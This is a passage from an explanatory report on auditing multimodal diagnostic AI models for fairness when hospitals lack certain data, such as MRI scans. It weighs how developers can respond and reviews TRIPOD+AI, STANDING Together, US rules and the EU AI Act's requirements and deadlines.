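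If Hospital B scans only some patients, the auditor gives each patient at Hospital A the missing-data pattern of a similar patient at Hospital B, matched on age, patient group and other recorded facts. Matching preserves differences between groups in how often data are missing, which random removal erases. It cannot reproduce doctors' decisions based on suspicions they did not record. The method also works in only one direction, because the auditor can hide a scan from Hospital A but cannot create a real one for a patient at Hospital B.

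### Comparison with a simpler model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of diagnostic AI, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) argue that a multimodal system must add value over the best single-modality test and remain robust when data are missing. Average performance across all patients cannot establish both. The multimodal model might easily beat a notes-only model at Hospital A but lose to it at Hospital B, where patients lack the scan its fusion layer was built to use.

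The comparison therefore has to use the same patients and the same number of false alarms, separately for each observation pattern. At Hospital B, which has both notes and blood results, a model trained on the two together is also a useful comparison. If that model catches 70% of ill patients and the multimodal model catches 62%, Hospital B's patients are worse off with the multimodal model.

### What to do when a model fails

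A developer whose model fails at poorly equipped sites can collect the missing modality, restrict the model to sites that have it, supply a simpler model, or let the model abstain. Here is what each might mean for 100 ill patients at Hospital B, with the number of false alarms held constant:

| Response | Ill patients flagged | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the multimodal model | 62 | No patient has a scan |
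| Send patients elsewhere for an MRI | 54 | 60 can travel, and the model catches 90% of them |
| Restrict use to hospitals with MRI | 0 | Doctors work without a model |
| Supply a model for notes and blood | 70 | Trained on patients from both hospitals |
| Let the simpler model abstain | 45 | It answers for 50 patients and catches 90% of them |

Collecting the modality is the only response that gives the model more information about the patient. It may also help with diagnosis and treatment apart from the model. But a standard scanner costs over $1 million, and a poor hospital might do more good by spending that money elsewhere. Sending patients to another hospital shifts part of the cost to them, and those who cannot travel or take time off work get nothing unless a simpler model is available to them. With that model, the total in the second row would rise from 54 to 82.

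A cheaper option is to scan a random sample of Hospital B's patients. This would not directly help most patients there, but it would restore positivity and show whether Hospital A's scans are a reasonable guide to what scans at Hospital B would reveal.

Restricting use protects patients from a model that performs badly for them, but it also denies them access to the tool, so any benefit goes to hospitals that were already better equipped. Restriction is the right choice if even the simpler model does worse than doctors on their own, which the developer would have to test at Hospital B.

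A simpler model will often be the best immediate response to structural absence. Patients assessed with it still get less accurate predictions than those at Hospital A, and raising its sensitivity would cause more false alarms and unnecessary journeys for scans. Developers also have to maintain and audit two models. If the simpler model is acceptable, it could weaken the case for buying a scanner, although a hospital that cannot afford a scanner may have no better option.

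Abstention makes sense when the model can identify the patients for whom its predictions are unreliable. But if it abstains whenever an MRI is missing, the effect at Hospital B is the same as a ban. Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. In the last row of the table, sensitivity is 90% among ill patients who get a prediction but 45% among all ill patients. An audit should report both figures and the abstention rate for each group.

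### What TRIPOD+AI asks

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies that develop or evaluate models for diagnosis or prognosis. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items, several of which concern missing data and subgroups:

| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 11 | "Describe how missing data were handled. Provide reasons for omitting any data" |
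| 20b | The "amount of missing data", overall and for each data source or setting where applicable, and "any differences across key demographic groups" |
| 23a | "model performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups" |
| 23b | "If examined, report results of any heterogeneity in model performance across clusters" |
| 27a | How "poor quality or unavailable input data" should be "assessed and handled" when the model is in use |

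None of these items requires a study to report accuracy separately for patients with and without each modality. A study could report that 27% of patients had an X-ray, explain that it replaced missing X-rays with zeros, and give the AUROC for men and women. It would address much of the list without showing how well the model works for women who lack an X-ray.

Item 27a comes closest, because developers must explain what a hospital should do when an input is unavailable. They don't have to report how accurate the model is when the hospital follows those instructions. Item 23b covers differences between clusters, such as hospitals, but only if the researchers looked for them. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model.

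Researchers could still use it to publish the audit described here. They could report results by observation pattern under item 23a if they treated patients without a modality as a key subgroup. Item 10 calls for a justification of the size of the evaluation data, which they could give for the smallest important combination of modalities as well as for the total.

### What STANDING Together asks

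*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them.

Under item 1.3c, dataset creators should report "the proportion, nature, and causes of missing data (if known)", especially when some groups consistently lack more data than others. Unlike TRIPOD+AI, the item includes causes. However, Alderman and colleagues define missing data as information that is absent where one would expect it. The item might therefore not cover structural absence, because a hospital without a scanner could argue that nobody expected an MRI there.

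Item 1.3e should reveal non-random missingness of modalities, because it requires dataset creators to identify "areas where exclusion may have been introduced into the data collection process". According to its explanation, they should report differences in data availability between groups, such as one ethnic group having fewer scan results than others. The possible causes it lists include barriers to care, different practices at the hospitals that a community attends, and risk calculators that use ethnicity.

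The recommendations for users concern the model. Users should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance or harm (item 2.2a), "report performance of the AI health technology" for each of these groups (item 2.2d), and look for at-risk groups that nobody anticipated (item 2.2e). They should also investigate whether a dataset's limitations are "systematically different across relevant groups" and report differences that could make performance unequal (item 2.3a).

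A developer who followed all of these recommendations would probably discover that lower-income patients had fewer scans and less accurate predictions. However, the recommendations do not require developers to report the two findings in one table, which an auditor needs to tell whether the missing scans explain the lower accuracy. They are also voluntary, although Alderman and colleagues note that funders or regulators may choose to make them compulsory.

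### The position in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that companies report performance in relevant subgroups as well as overall. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final, so it cannot by itself require companies to break down results by which modalities were available.

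Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patient care. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

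The duty to identify tools depends on what their inputs measure, so it can miss multimodal models. A model that uses only scans and blood results has no input that measures race, even if the pattern of missing scans reveals it. The general prohibition on discrimination still covers such a model, but a hospital that searched only for demographic inputs would not find it. The rule does not require accuracy figures for patients who lack a modality.

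### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training and test data for high-risk AI systems to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose. Developers must identify gaps in the data, examine it for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct those biases. They must also consider the setting in which people will use the system, which could include a hospital's equipment. Article 13 requires the system's instructions to describe its performance for specific groups of people where appropriate.

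A regulator could reasonably read these provisions as covering a modality that is missing mostly at poor hospitals. But neither article explicitly requires results for each combination of modalities, so a company could satisfy the wording on groups by reporting results separately for age and sex groups.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to two different dates:

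| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on a separate list, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later date, and the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that their deadline moved back by one year. The 2028 date therefore applies to most diagnostic models. Emergency triage systems are also on the list of stand-alone uses, so some may face the earlier deadline. Until then, companies must still comply with the EU's existing laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests.

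A model already on the market by the deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If public authorities are meant to use it, the developer and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older model that nobody had checked against Article 10.

The 2026 regulation also makes some audits easier. Its new Article 4a lets developers and the hospitals that use their systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. But they may not pass the sensitive data to another party, so an audit of several hospitals might have to run separately at each one and combine only the totals. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which could make the audit harder to repeat.

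Article 10 of the AI Act may never apply to medical devices in its present form. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product laws already provide equivalent protection, and Article 10 is among the provisions it may limit.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by keeping medical devices within the AI Act but exempting them from its high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. The Commission could add specific requirements later. Legislators did not include such an exemption in the Digital Omnibus, but the proposal is still before them as part of a wider reform of medical device law. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely retained the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.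 Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on a final version.
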